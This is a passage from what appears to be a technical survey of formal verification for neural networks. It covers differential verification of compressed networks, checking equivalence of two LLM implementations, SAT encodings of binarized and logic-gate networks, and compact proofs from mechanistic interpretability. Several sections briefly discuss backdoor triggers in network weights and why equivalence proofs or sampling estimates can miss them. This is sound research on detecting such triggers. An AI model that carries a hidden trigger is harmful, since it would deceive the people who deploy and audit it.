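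This requirement can hold over large regions because it excludes inputs near a tie, where compression is most likely to change the answer. The developers tested it on networks of 40 to 160 units that sort particle jets from CERN's Large Hadron Collider into five classes. VeryDiff proved the requirement in 77 of 1,600 problems, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN. It found counterexamples in another 1,427, so most of the unproved cases were real differences between the networks. Pruning had reduced the accuracy of some copies from about 75% to below 50%.

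For one network with 40 units, VeryDiff took five minutes to prove that the copy agrees with the original wherever the original's confidence is at least δ = 0.9. Without difference bounds, it had covered only 19% of the input region after ten minutes. Some other proofs needed δ = 0.9999999, so their guarantees cover very few inputs. The original can also be confident and wrong.

### Bounds instead of matches

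Differential verification resembles SAT sweeping, in which an exact internal match lets the tool merge two units and discard the logic behind them. A bound on a difference doesn't allow this. The term (w₁ − w₂)y₂ contains a unit's output, so the tool must track the possible values in the networks as well as the differences between them.

Differences can also grow from layer to layer. If each layer could double a difference of 0.001, the bound would be 0.064 after six layers and more than 1,000 after 20. The true difference may stay small because increases and decreases often cancel, but the tool can't always prove this. VeryDiff gained less from difference bounds on networks with four hidden layers than on networks with two. Its developers attribute this partly to larger differences in the weights and suspect that slack accumulating in the bounds is another cause.

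The method also assumes that paired units compute similar functions. Suppose a network computes the same function as f but has its two units in the opposite order. Pairing units by position then compares ReLU(x) with ReLU(−x). For inputs from −1 to 1, the rules above give a bound of 4 on the difference between the two networks' outputs, even though the outputs are always equal. Analyzing each network separately would give a bound of 2.

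Swapping the units back solves this case, but other networks have no suitable pairing of units. On inputs from −1 to 1, the one-unit network ReLU(x + 1) − 1 also outputs x. Its unit differs from ReLU(x) by up to 1 and from ReLU(−x) by up to 2, so it matches neither unit of f. A complete verifier can still prove the networks equal by considering positive and negative inputs separately. In a large network, though, it would lose the shortcut that difference bounds provide. A SAT solver has a similar problem when it compares multipliers with different architectures.

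Two networks trained from different random starting weights can differ in all these ways, since ordinary training doesn't make units in the same position compute the same thing. The tests above compared each original only with copies made from it, so they don't show how the method would perform on separately trained networks. In one set of small classifiers, VeryDiff's speed-ups were largest when the weights had changed least. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) recommends differential verification for networks with the same architecture and similar weights. It extends VeryDiff to compare a network with a copy that replaces each activation function with a polynomial so that it can process encrypted data.

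If both networks are the same and only the inputs differ, the units correspond perfectly. Researchers use this to study global robustness, which requires that similar inputs always give similar outputs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, bound the difference between two runs of one network. When the bound is too loose, they split into cases by which run gives a unit the larger value, rather than by whether the unit is on. This solved more of the 817 problems than splitting on individual units. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adapts VeryDiff's method to the same task.

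### Two programs for one language model

Language models are far too large for these tools, but engineers often need to compare two programs that run the same model. Hugging Face's Transformers library contains standard implementations of many models, and vLLM contains implementations rewritten for speed. Both load the same weights. A mistake in the rewriting may make the output slightly wrong without causing a crash.

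Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, describe a system called Emerge that looks for such mistakes. It treats each program as a graph whose nodes are operations on whole arrays of numbers, such as multiplying two matrices, and works as follows:

1. It runs both programs on sample inputs and records the operations and their results.
2. It matches the inputs and weights of the two programs by comparing their values. One program may store a matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so Emerge also tries simple rearrangements.
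3. If both programs apply the same operation to matched inputs, it matches the results too.
4. If two other results have nearly the same values, it proposes a general rule that would make them equal.
5. It checks the rule. If the rule passes, it matches the results and continues towards the outputs.

GPT-2 provides an example of such a rule. Transformers uses an operation called addmm where vLLM uses one called linear. Emerge proposes that

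linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c),

where transpose swaps rows and columns. Both sides multiply a by c and add b. Once the rule has passed, Emerge can reuse it in every layer.

Emerge reported that the two programs were equivalent for models from five families, taking 11 seconds for the smallest, a 70-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and 350 seconds for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. It can handle such large models because it works like SAT sweeping, with rules that are meant to be exact, so it doesn't have to bound any unit's value or track an error that grows from layer to layer. A rule about matrix multiplication also applies to matrices of any size.

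The result is not a complete proof. Emerge used 86 rules across the five models, counting a rule once for each model that needed it. An SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to numbers and arrays, proved 64 of them, and the other 22 only passed random tests. These 22 include rules for attention, where vLLM combines several steps into one optimized routine that the solver can't analyze. Zhan and colleagues found no case in which a tested rule led to a wrong match, but they acknowledge that one could.

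The solver also treats numbers as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore pass the check but give slightly different results. If two possible next words have almost equal scores, the difference could change which one the model outputs.

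Emerge's comparison of weights is also approximate. By default it accepts values that agree to within about 0.01, so it could treat weights of 1 and 0.999 as the same. It covers only the operations that the sample inputs trigger, which is a serious gap for models that send different inputs through different parts of the network. Zhan and colleagues tested Emerge on 13 known bugs, and it missed three, including two in branches that the sample inputs never reached.

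Emerge is more convincing as a way of finding bugs. It detected the other ten and found eight new problems, which the software's developers confirmed. In one, vLLM left out a scaling step that an early Qwen model needs for long inputs.

Even a complete proof of this kind would reveal nothing about what the model has learned. The rule for linear and addmm holds for every matrix c, whether its numbers come from training or a random number generator. Proving that a model adds numbers correctly would require comparing it with a description of addition, not with another program that runs the same weights. If training had left a hidden trigger in those weights, both programs would contain it and still be equivalent.

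## A digit classifier reduced to Boolean logic

Verifiers for ReLU networks track ranges of real numbers, whereas hardware checkers track exact bits. This difference may not explain why proofs about networks are so much harder, because a deployed network also runs on bits, and an engineer could in principle write it out as gates and build a miter. Some researchers have trained networks whose units each output a single bit, and these networks show how much easier proof becomes without continuous numbers.

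### How many gates a layer needs

A 32-bit floating-point number works like scientific notation in binary. It has a sign, an 8-bit exponent and a 24-bit significand, whose first bit is implied. To multiply an input by a weight and add the result to a running total, a simple circuit needs very roughly 6,000 gates:

| Step | Approximate gates |
|---|---|
| Multiply the two significands | 3,300 |
| Shift one number so that the binary points line up | 900 |
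| Add | 250 |
| Shift the result back and round it | 1,000 |
| Handle exponents, signs and special values | 500 |

The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 pixels. A layer of 100 units that each take all 784 pixels as input performs 78,400 of these multiply-adds, which take about 470 million gates. The weights are fixed after training, so a synthesis program could remove the partial products for every weight bit that is 0, perhaps half of them. That would still leave more than 300 million gates, over 800 times as many as in the largest chip that Subramanyan and colleagues analyzed.

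Boolean solvers also handle these gates badly. Multiplying by a fixed weight is easier than multiplying two unknown numbers, but the running total still passes through long chains of XOR gates. The shifts are also a problem because their distances depend on the exponents, which depend on the image, so one bit of a product can end up in any of dozens of positions.

Comparing two implementations is even harder if they add the products in different orders, because they may share few intermediate totals. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, cite an earlier finding that software verifiers couldn't prove that different matrix multiplication algorithms were equivalent for arrays larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

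### A unit that counts

A binarized network avoids this arithmetic. Each weight is 1 or −1, and each unit outputs one bit, which is 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. For example, a unit with inputs A, B and C might output 1 exactly when

A + B − C ≥ 1.

Since −C equals (NOT C) − 1, this is the same as

A + B + (NOT C) ≥ 2.

The unit therefore checks whether at least two of the three conditions A, B and NOT C are true. An engineer can put any binarized unit in this form by inverting each input whose weight is −1 and raising the threshold by the number of inverted inputs.

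Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, turn such a unit into a Boolean formula by keeping a running count:

| Conditions read so far | At least one is true | At least two are true |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | never |
| A, B | A OR B | A AND B |
| A, B, NOT C | not needed | (A AND B) OR ((NOT C) AND (A OR B)) |

The last entry is the unit's output. It is also the formula for a carry in the ripple-carry adder, with NOT C as the incoming carry. A unit with n inputs and a threshold of k needs about n × k entries, each taking a couple of gates.

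Exact equality makes sense again for units like this, even when their weights are irregular. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a unit with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and a threshold of 0.52. It gives the same output as the unit above on all eight inputs, because the small differences in the weights never move the sum across the threshold. The trained absolute-value network had no threshold, so similar differences made it wrong at every input except zero.

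Binarized networks often rescale each sum with real-valued constants before comparing it with the threshold. Narodytska and colleagues include these constants in the threshold and then round it. The rounding doesn't change the result of the comparison because the sums are whole numbers, and a whole number is at least −1.27 exactly when it is at least −1.

They trained digit classifiers with 500 units in four layers, followed by an output layer, and asked whether small changes to an image could change its label. The formulas had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average. With a limit of five minutes per image and changes of at most one brightness level per pixel, a SAT solver settled 180 of 200 ordinary digits. For digits on photographic backgrounds, the results depended strongly on the size of the change:

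| Largest change to each pixel | Settled, out of 200 | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 191 | 138 |
| 3 levels | 107 | 20 |
| 5 levels | 104 | 3 |

These are local proofs about particular images, like most proofs for ReLU networks. Narodytska and colleagues also gave a formula for checking whether two binarized networks label every image the same way, which amounts to a miter. Their experiments tested only robustness.

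### Compiling a classifier into a diagram

Shi and colleagues built an exact diagram of a whole classifier, which can be used to answer many questions without a new search for each. Each network distinguished two digits in images of 16 × 16 black or white pixels, so there were 2^256 possible images. It applied a 3 × 3 filter to get a 7 × 7 grid, then a 2 × 2 filter to get a 3 × 3 grid, and a final unit chose the digit. The researchers trained the networks with smooth units and then replaced these with on-off units, so their exact results apply only to the on-off versions.

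Their program built a decision diagram for each unit and joined the diagrams into a circuit. It then converted the circuit, gate by gate, into a sentential decision diagram, a generalization of a binary decision diagram that can be exponentially smaller. A program can then count the inputs that produce a particular answer, in time proportional to the diagram's size.

A network that separated 0s from 1s with 98.74% accuracy had a diagram of only 5,900 nodes. Two networks that separated 1s from 2s had even smaller ones. They had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting weights:

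| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the diagram | 1,298 | 203 |
| Pixel flips needed to change the answer, average over all 2^256 images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| The same, for the hardest image to change | 27 | 13 |
| The same, average over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

To calculate the average over all possible images, the program finds the images whose classification stays the same when any single pixel is flipped, then uses that set to find those whose classification stays the same when any two are flipped, and so on, counting the images at each stage. Nearly all possible images are noise, and the average makes network 1 look much more robust than it is on real digits.

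The diagrams also showed which pixels affect the networks' answers. In one image of a 0, three white pixels were enough to make the network classify it as a 0, whatever the other 253 pixels were. Shi and colleagues filled in the other pixels to make an image that looks like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. They also found pixels that never affect the answer, some of them because the final unit doesn't depend on one of the filters. The diagram proves that this filter is irrelevant for every image, which an experiment that switched it off on sample images could only suggest.

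### How precise weights make diagrams grow

A unit with on-off signals can still need a large decision diagram. As the diagram tests the unit's inputs, it has to keep track of the running total. If 256 weights are all 1 or −1, the total is always a whole number from −256 to 256, so the diagram must distinguish at most 513 totals at any point. With arbitrary real weights, almost every combination of inputs could have its own total. The general upper bound on the diagram's size for a unit with n inputs grows as 2^(n/2), or 2^128 for 256 inputs.

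Shi and colleagues measured this effect on a single unit that read all 256 pixels and separated 0s from 1s. Its accuracy was about 97.8% when its weights had one decimal digit of precision and 98.6% when they had two. The diagram grew exponentially with the number of digits, and all ten attempts with five digits ran out of memory. Rounding the weights therefore made the unit much easier to analyze with little loss of accuracy, but it also changed the unit slightly.

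### Counting inputs without listing them

Many networks are too large to compile, but a program may still be able to estimate how many inputs violate a property. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) does this by adding random conditions to a formula whose solutions are the violating inputs. One condition might require a random selection of input bits to contain an even number of 1s, and about half the solutions would satisfy it. If a SAT solver finds that nine solutions remain after 20 such conditions, the estimate is 9 × 2^20, or about 9.4 million.

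The user chooses how close the estimate must be to the true count and with what confidence, for example within a factor of 1.8 with 80% confidence. Baluta and colleagues found that their program's running time didn't depend on the true count, so the method can detect extremely rare violations, unlike ordinary random testing. It can also estimate how many inputs get different answers from two networks.

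They tested 84 binarized networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, and their program solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas, each within 24 hours. One test used networks with a hidden trigger, a pattern that makes the network give a label chosen by an attacker. The trigger's success rate on test images could differ greatly from its success rate on all possible images containing it. However, the analyst must already know the trigger, and the count treats every pattern of input bits as equally likely.

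By 2025, solvers could also produce certificates for these results. Translating every unit into clauses can produce millions of clauses for a network of a few hundred units. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, instead extend a SAT solver to treat each unit as a single counting constraint. If a unit needs at least 50 true conditions and the solver has found 50, the solver sets the unit's output to 1 without working through intermediate counts. A separate, formally verified program then checks the solver's proof.

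| Queries with fully certified answers | New method | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs that no violating input exists | 99% | 62% |
| Approximate counts | 86% | 4% |

The checking also exposed a bug in the new solver. An earlier solver by Jia and Rinard also kept units as counting conditions and could handle networks with thousands of units, but standard proof checkers couldn't confirm its results.

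### Networks trained as gates

A logic-gate network is even closer to ordinary hardware, because after training it is a netlist. Each unit is a gate with two inputs, and training selects one of the 16 possible Boolean functions for it. The wiring is random and stays fixed.

In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on personal data to predict, for example, income or credit risk. Each network had three layers of 50 to 300 gates. The researchers wanted to prove that if a network is confident enough about one person, changing only that person's gender or ethnicity can't change its answer. Such a proof would cover every possible pair of inputs, so it would be far more general than a proof about small changes to one image.

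They joined two copies of each network, much as in a miter, and ran the SAT solver Kissat on the result. For one network with 300 gates per layer, every query took less than ten seconds. But when they searched for the lowest confidence at which the property holds, most credit-risk networks with 150 or more gates per layer exceeded the eight-hour limit. A network with three layers of 150 gates has 450 gates, not many more than the 384 in the 64-bit ripple-carry adder.

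Other factors clearly matter more than size here. One is that the two copies receive different inputs, so fewer of their signals match. Another is the output layer, where the network chooses an answer by counting the 1s in each class's block of gates and comparing the counts. Kresse and colleagues encode this step with sorting circuits, which are known to be hard for SAT solvers. On an income-prediction task, enlarging the output layer greatly increased the solving time, while enlarging only the earlier layers had little effect. They also suspect that the number of input bits matters.

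### When finite precision is harder in theory

Most networks use numbers with more than one bit but finite precision. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) studies the complexity of finding an allowed input that gives a forbidden output. Linear conditions define these inputs and outputs with lists of inequalities like those for ACAS Xu. Bit-level conditions can also apply AND, OR and NOT to the individual bits of a number.

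| Arithmetic | Linear conditions | Bit-level conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | not studied |
| Weights already in a finite format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, with a fixed-point format stated separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, with a floating-point format stated separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and most researchers think its hardest problems are harder than any in NP. If the weights are in a finite format, a violating input is a short certificate that the property fails, because anyone can check it by running the network. Limiting precision doesn't make the worst case easy, since the proof of hardness needs only the constants 0, 1/2 and 1, which any useful format can represent.

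Verification becomes harder when the number format is specified separately by its width and the conditions concern individual bits. A width of a million takes only 20 bits to write down, but each input number then has a million bits, so the certificate is no longer short. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the added difficulty to the richer conditions, and say that many people have wrongly blamed quantization, the move to limited precision. But their results suggest that neither bit-level conditions nor a separately specified width makes the problem harder on its own. For a network already stored in 32-bit numbers, verification stays in the same complexity class as with exact arithmetic.

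Real numbers can even make verification easier in practice, because one linear program can cover every input with the same activation pattern. Rounding turns each straight piece of the network's graph into tiny steps, so the linear program no longer describes the network exactly. If the variables must be whole numbers, deciding whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution is NP-complete.

### Proofs that don't hold for the running code

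Ignoring rounding can make a proof wrong about the program that actually runs. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use instead of ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|).

With real numbers, its output never falls as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. A verifier that assumes real arithmetic would therefore prove a property that the code violates.

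The same mismatch can affect whole networks. According to Alsmann and colleagues, Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that it can invalidate a verifier's guarantees. Manino and colleagues likewise report that rounding errors are large enough to invalidate many safety proofs. Suppose a verifier proves that the correct label always leads by at least 0.000001, but rounding can change the lead by 0.00001. An attacker could then look for an input near a tie where the running program gives the wrong label. A proof with a larger margin would still hold only if the engineer could also prove a limit on the rounding error.

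That limit depends on details such as the order in which the program adds numbers. Common formats for exchanging networks, such as ONNX, don't record enough of these details. A netlist defines one Boolean function, but the same network file can give slightly different functions on different software or hardware.

Tools that verify ordinary software can model rounding exactly. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answers in advance, sometimes from trying every possible input, which is feasible for a function of one 32-bit number because there are only about 4.3 billion. On average, the tools gave the right answer in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

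### What remains without continuous numbers

Binarized networks avoid most of these problems. Two units can be exactly equal even when their trained weights differ, so a solver can merge them as it merges two carries. Their sums are whole numbers, so rounding errors don't accumulate from layer to layer.

But a layer usually passes on much more information than one stage of an adder. Berman's bound on the size of a BDD is small for an adder's top sum bit because at most three wires cross any point. In the digit classifiers of Narodytska and colleagues, 200 wires leave the first layer, so the bound is at least 784 × 2^200 nodes, which is too large to be useful. The networks that Shi and colleagues compiled narrow to a 3 × 3 grid for each filter before the final decision, which may help explain why their diagrams stayed so small.

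Binarizing an existing network also changes its function. A proof about the binarized copy applies to the original only if someone also proves that the two agree closely enough, and that second proof must handle the real-valued arithmetic that binarizing removed.

The larger gap is the lack of a specification. An adder must output a + b, but nobody has written down which of the 2^256 black-and-white images show a 0. Although the diagram gives the network's output for every image, an equivalence checker has nothing to compare it with. In the example with three fixed pixels, a person had to recognize that the image looked like a 1.

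## A small transformer that finds the largest number

Finding the largest number in a list has an exact specification, as addition does, whereas nobody can write down exactly which images show a 0. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the largest number, worked out their method, and used that explanation to prove how often they are right. This closely resembles the task of a chip analyst who has recovered a module and wants to prove that it adds.

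They call the result a compact proof because it is shorter than a check of every input. The proof's length also indicates how good the explanation is, much as compression did for descriptions of a netlist.

### A network with 8,320 weights

In the main experiment, each input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible lists. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Each network was trained on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the total, and training took less than an hour on an ordinary processor. On average, the networks give the right answer for 99.92% of all lists.

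The networks have a single attention layer and no ReLU units. The layer gives each number in the list an attention score a and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = e^(aᵢ) / (e^(a₁) + e^(a₂) + e^(a₃) + e^(a₄))

A number t adds C(t, j) to the score of each possible answer j, in proportion to its weight. The last number in the list also adds an amount D(t₄, j) directly, without passing through the attention layer. The total score of answer j is therefore

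w₁C(t₁, j) + w₂C(t₂, j) + w₃C(t₃, j) + w₄C(t₄, j) + D(t₄, j),

plus small corrections that depend on the positions of the numbers. The network's answer is the j with the highest score.

With those corrections, the formula is exact because it only rearranges the network's arithmetic. Multiplying the weight matrices together gives tables of C, D and attention scores, each with 64 × 64 entries. Two smaller tables hold the effects of position.

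### What the tables contain

The networks use a simple method: they attend mostly to the largest number and copy it. The averages over all 151 networks show this clearly:

| Table | Typical contents |
|---|---|
| Attention scores | Rise by 1.24 when the number rises by 1, almost regardless of the last number |
| Copying, C | Each number adds about 21.7 more to its own score than to another answer's |
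| Direct path, D | Entries of about 2.5 in size |
| Effect of position on attention | About 0.3 |

Since e^1.24 is about 3.4, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. For the list 50, 12, 49, 3, with the average figures, 50 gets 77% of the attention, 49 gets 23%, and the others get almost none. The answer 50 then scores about 12 points higher than 49, and the direct path is likely to change that gap by far less.

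The list 50, 49, 49, 49 is much harder. The three 49s have a combined weight of 47%, so 50 leads by only about 1.5 points, and the direct path could reverse that lead. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, which often add more to some other answer's score than to their own. This has little effect on accuracy, because only one list in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers from 0 to 6.

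When Gross and colleagues switched off the effect of position on attention, average accuracy only changed from 99.92% to 99.93%. This small change supports the explanation, but an average doesn't show how much position could matter for any particular list. In a proof, they have to assume each unexplained part takes its worst possible value.

### From weight matrices to a guarantee

The proof must show that the network's accuracy is at least some number b when all lists are equally likely. It has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain program, given the weights of any network of this kind, never returns a number higher than that network's accuracy. People prove this theorem once. The second part is a record of the program running on one network. This record makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations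 in the run.

The simplest such program runs the network on every list and counts the right answers. It gives the exact accuracy without needing an explanation of how the network works, but takes about 2^47 operations.

A much shorter proof starts from a fact about weighted averages. Suppose m is the largest number in the list and j is a wrong answer. Let L(t) = C(t, j) − C(t, m) be the advantage that copying t gives to j, and let d be the advantage that the direct path gives to j. Leaving out position, m beats j when

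w₁L(t₁) + w₂L(t₂) + w₃L(t₃) + w₄L(t₄) + d < 0.

Multiplying by the sum of the four exponentials, which is always positive, turns this into

h(t₁) + h(t₂) + h(t₃) + h(t₄) < 0, where h(t) = e^(a(t)) × (L(t) + d).

Each number now contributes separately to the total, so the total for the list 7, 30, 50, 20 is halfway between the totals for 7, 7, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. If both of those totals are negative, the total for the first list must be negative too, so the program never has to check that list.

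Gross and colleagues call a list "pure" if it contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. They prove that checking pure lists is enough even when position matters. The program then works as follows:

1. It multiplies the weight matrices to get the five tables.
2. It goes through every combination of the largest number, the last number, the other number and how many copies of that other number there are. With four positions, there are 178,816 combinations.
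3. For each combination, it calculates how close any wrong answer could come to winning. It adds the largest effect that position could have on the scores. It also tries the copies in the positions that attract the most attention and in those that attract the least, because the theorem shows that no other order can be worse.
4. It keeps the "other" numbers for which no wrong answer can win, and counts all the lists that mix only those numbers.
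5. It divides the count by 16,777,216.

Suppose a list of four numbers ends in 20, and its largest number, 50, appears only once. There are 3 × 50² = 7,500 such lists, because the 50 can be in any of the first three positions and the other two can each hold any number from 0 to 49. If the check succeeds for numbers from 0 to 47 but fails for 48 and 49, the program counts 3 × 48² = 6,912 of these lists as correct.

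The remaining 588 lists may include many that the network gets right. If 48, 48, 50, 20 fails, for example, the program also leaves 48, 3, 50, 20 unproved, although 48 appears only once in it. This is one reason the proved accuracy, which averages 95.3%, is lower than the true accuracy. The proof takes about 2^25 operations, and checking every list would take about four million times as many. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible values (64 here).

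The theorem assumes the network's arithmetic is exact, but the program and the network both use rounded numbers. Gross and colleagues leave bounding that difference to future work.

### Why the proof is about accuracy

No proof could show that these networks always return the largest number, because most of them don't. An accuracy of 99.92% leaves about 13,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million lists. An equivalence checker would return one list that the network gets wrong as a counterexample, and the analyst would learn nothing about the other lists.

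A proved accuracy of 95.3% means that the network disagrees with its specification on at most 4.7% of lists, but it is a poor estimate of the actual accuracy. Testing the network on a million random lists would normally measure its accuracy to within 0.01 percentage points, with far less computation than running it on every possible list.

A different advantage of the proof is that it identifies particular lists on which the network's answer is certainly right, so an attacker who chooses the input can't make the network fail on those lists. If some lists are more common in use than others, the program can also recalculate the bound with new weights for each group of lists. But the proof gives no guarantee for the lists the program couldn't certify, and an attacker would choose from those.

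### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The cubic proof uses little of the explanation beyond the division into tables. It checks the entries one by one, without using any pattern in them. A proof can be shorter if it uses the fact that attention rises steadily with the size of the number.

For instance, a number five below the maximum gets only about 1/480 as much attention. Instead of checking each number that far below the maximum separately, the program can therefore treat them all as one group and assume the worst copying behavior in the group. But it must then count a list as wrong if any number is too close to the maximum.

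Gross and colleagues tested the full check, the cubic proof and 100 of these shorter strategies, for a total of 102. The table gives average results over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2^21 | 34.9% |
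| Also summarize attention by its main pattern | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Also summarize the direct path | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| Use a cheaper treatment of attention instead | 2^21 | 31.6% |

The third and fourth rows use the same explanation and differ only in how they combine worst cases. Suppose one part of a score is 10y and another is −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z is between −1 and 1. The sum is z, so it can't be lower than −1. A program that finds the minimum of each part separately gets 0 from the first, with y = 0, and −11 from the second, with y = 1. Adding these gives −11, which the sum can't reach because y can't be both 0 and 1. Moving the average effect of y from the second part to the first before taking the minimums gives −1, the true minimum. Network verifiers that track separate intervals lose precision in the same way.

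With 64 possible numbers, the shorter proofs are a poor trade-off. They reduce an already fast calculation by a factor of about 16 but lower the guarantee by at least 25 percentage points. The saving would matter more for a model with a large vocabulary. With 50,000 possible words, for example, the cube of the vocabulary size is 1.25 × 10^14, while the square is 2.5 × 10^9.

Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers it must take from the network without assuming any pattern. The full check treats the network as an unknown table with 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million lists, for a total of 2^30 numbers. The cubic proof needs only the five tables, which have 12,800 entries in all. The shorter proofs need roughly 4,000 to 8,000 numbers.

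Across all the strategies, proofs that used more of the explanation had weaker bounds, but this doesn't necessarily count against the explanation. Within one type of proof, the same strategy could prove higher accuracy for networks whose attention tables followed a single pattern more closely. Shortening a proof discards details of the network, and the bound falls less if the explanation accurately describes what remains.

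### Leftovers that add up

Every row of the attention table rises in nearly the same way, and this main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. But the program has to multiply four matrices to get the table, and a shorter proof would simplify each matrix first. Each simplification leaves small errors that look like random noise, and the proof has to bound their combined effect.

Such a bound can quickly become useless, as a dot product shows. The dot product of two lists of 32 numbers, each 0.1 or −0.1, is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.06 in size. If all the products have the same sign, it is 0.32, nearly six times as much. Multiplying four matrices involves three sums of this kind, so the worst case can be about 180 times the typical one.

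A proof has to show that the products in a trained network don't all have the same sign. Multiplying out the matrices would show this, but the proof was meant to avoid that work. When Gross and colleagues simplified the individual matrices, the proved limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They call the error "structureless" because they know of no pattern that explains why it stays small. Leftovers from the direct path can weaken the accuracy bound just as much. With only a standard method for bounding them, one strategy proved an accuracy of 0.0003%, or about 57 lists out of 16.8 million.

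Proofs about adders don't have this problem, because when two internal carries match, there is no error to pass on. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks may have no short explanation of why the noise doesn't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behavior. These might give much better numbers for large networks, but they would not be proofs and could miss a hidden trigger.

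### Lists of up to 20 numbers

The same proof strategies also work for longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer lists, in four groups of 151. There are too many of these lists to check one by one, so they estimated the networks' true accuracy by sampling.

| Length of list | Possible numbers | Possible lists | Estimated accuracy | Accuracy from the cubic proof | Best average from a shorter proof |
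|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 10^9 | 99.9% | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 64 | 10^18 | 99.9% | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 10^21 | 99.7% | 88.2% | 62.2% |
| 20 | 64 | 10^36 | 99.5% | 88.4% | 56.1% |

With 20 numbers there are 2^120 possible lists, compared with 2^128 possible inputs for a 64-bit adder. Checking every list would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times as many as training the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof checks about 1.6 million combinations and takes less than two minutes. Although the first 19 numbers can be in about 10^17 different orders, the program needs to try only two arrangements for each combination.

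This shows that an explanation of a trained network can make a proof about it feasible when there are too many inputs to check. But the guarantee is much weaker than the adder's. Even with a proven accuracy of at least 88.4%, the network might be wrong on more than 10^35 lists.

### Modular addition and groups

These transformers lack the ReLU layers that most transformers have, and Gross and colleagues planned to study a network with ReLU units next. Yip and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to a transformer trained on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained on group operations, which include modular addition and combining two rearrangements of a list into one.

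*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that both projects proved useful bounds, and that more detailed explanations gave better ones. For group operations, the better explanation raised the bound without making the proof longer. The proofs are meant to test explanations, not to cover inputs that would be impossible to check directly. For example, a network that adds two numbers modulo 100 has only 10,000 possible inputs, and running it on all of them takes almost no time.

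Such a test is useful because experiments don't always settle which explanation is right. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case, noticed by Wu and colleagues, in which two research groups published explanations of how the same network did the same task. Both explanations appeared valid, but their mechanisms contradicted each other. With compact proofs, researchers can turn each explanation into a bound and compare the bounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess four approaches to interpretability and consider compact proofs promising because they take account of many of the qualities that philosophers of science look for in an explanation.

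An explanation can be right even if its bound is low. For the largest-number networks, a better way of adding up worst cases raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2% without changing the description of what the networks do. Comparing explanations by their bounds is fair only if researchers put similar effort into turning each one into a proof.

### Trying to automate the proofs

In all these projects, people had to write a new proof for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* explores generating proofs automatically with a crosscoder, a tool that learns to describe a network's internal values as combinations of "features". A crosscoder uses the same list of features for many layers, so a proof can follow a description of the input through the whole network.

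At each layer, the proof compares the network's actual values with those that the crosscoder describes. If a layer can enlarge a difference by a factor of at most K, then

error after the layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error from this layer.

As in differential verification, the bound can grow with each layer. Part of the new error arises because several features can affect the same unit, and the proof simplifies the calculation by keeping only the largest and bounding the effect of the rest. In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of a unit's input on average. Training crosscoders with a penalty for spreading a unit's input over many features raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the crosscoder's description, and to 80% with a 20% increase in its error.

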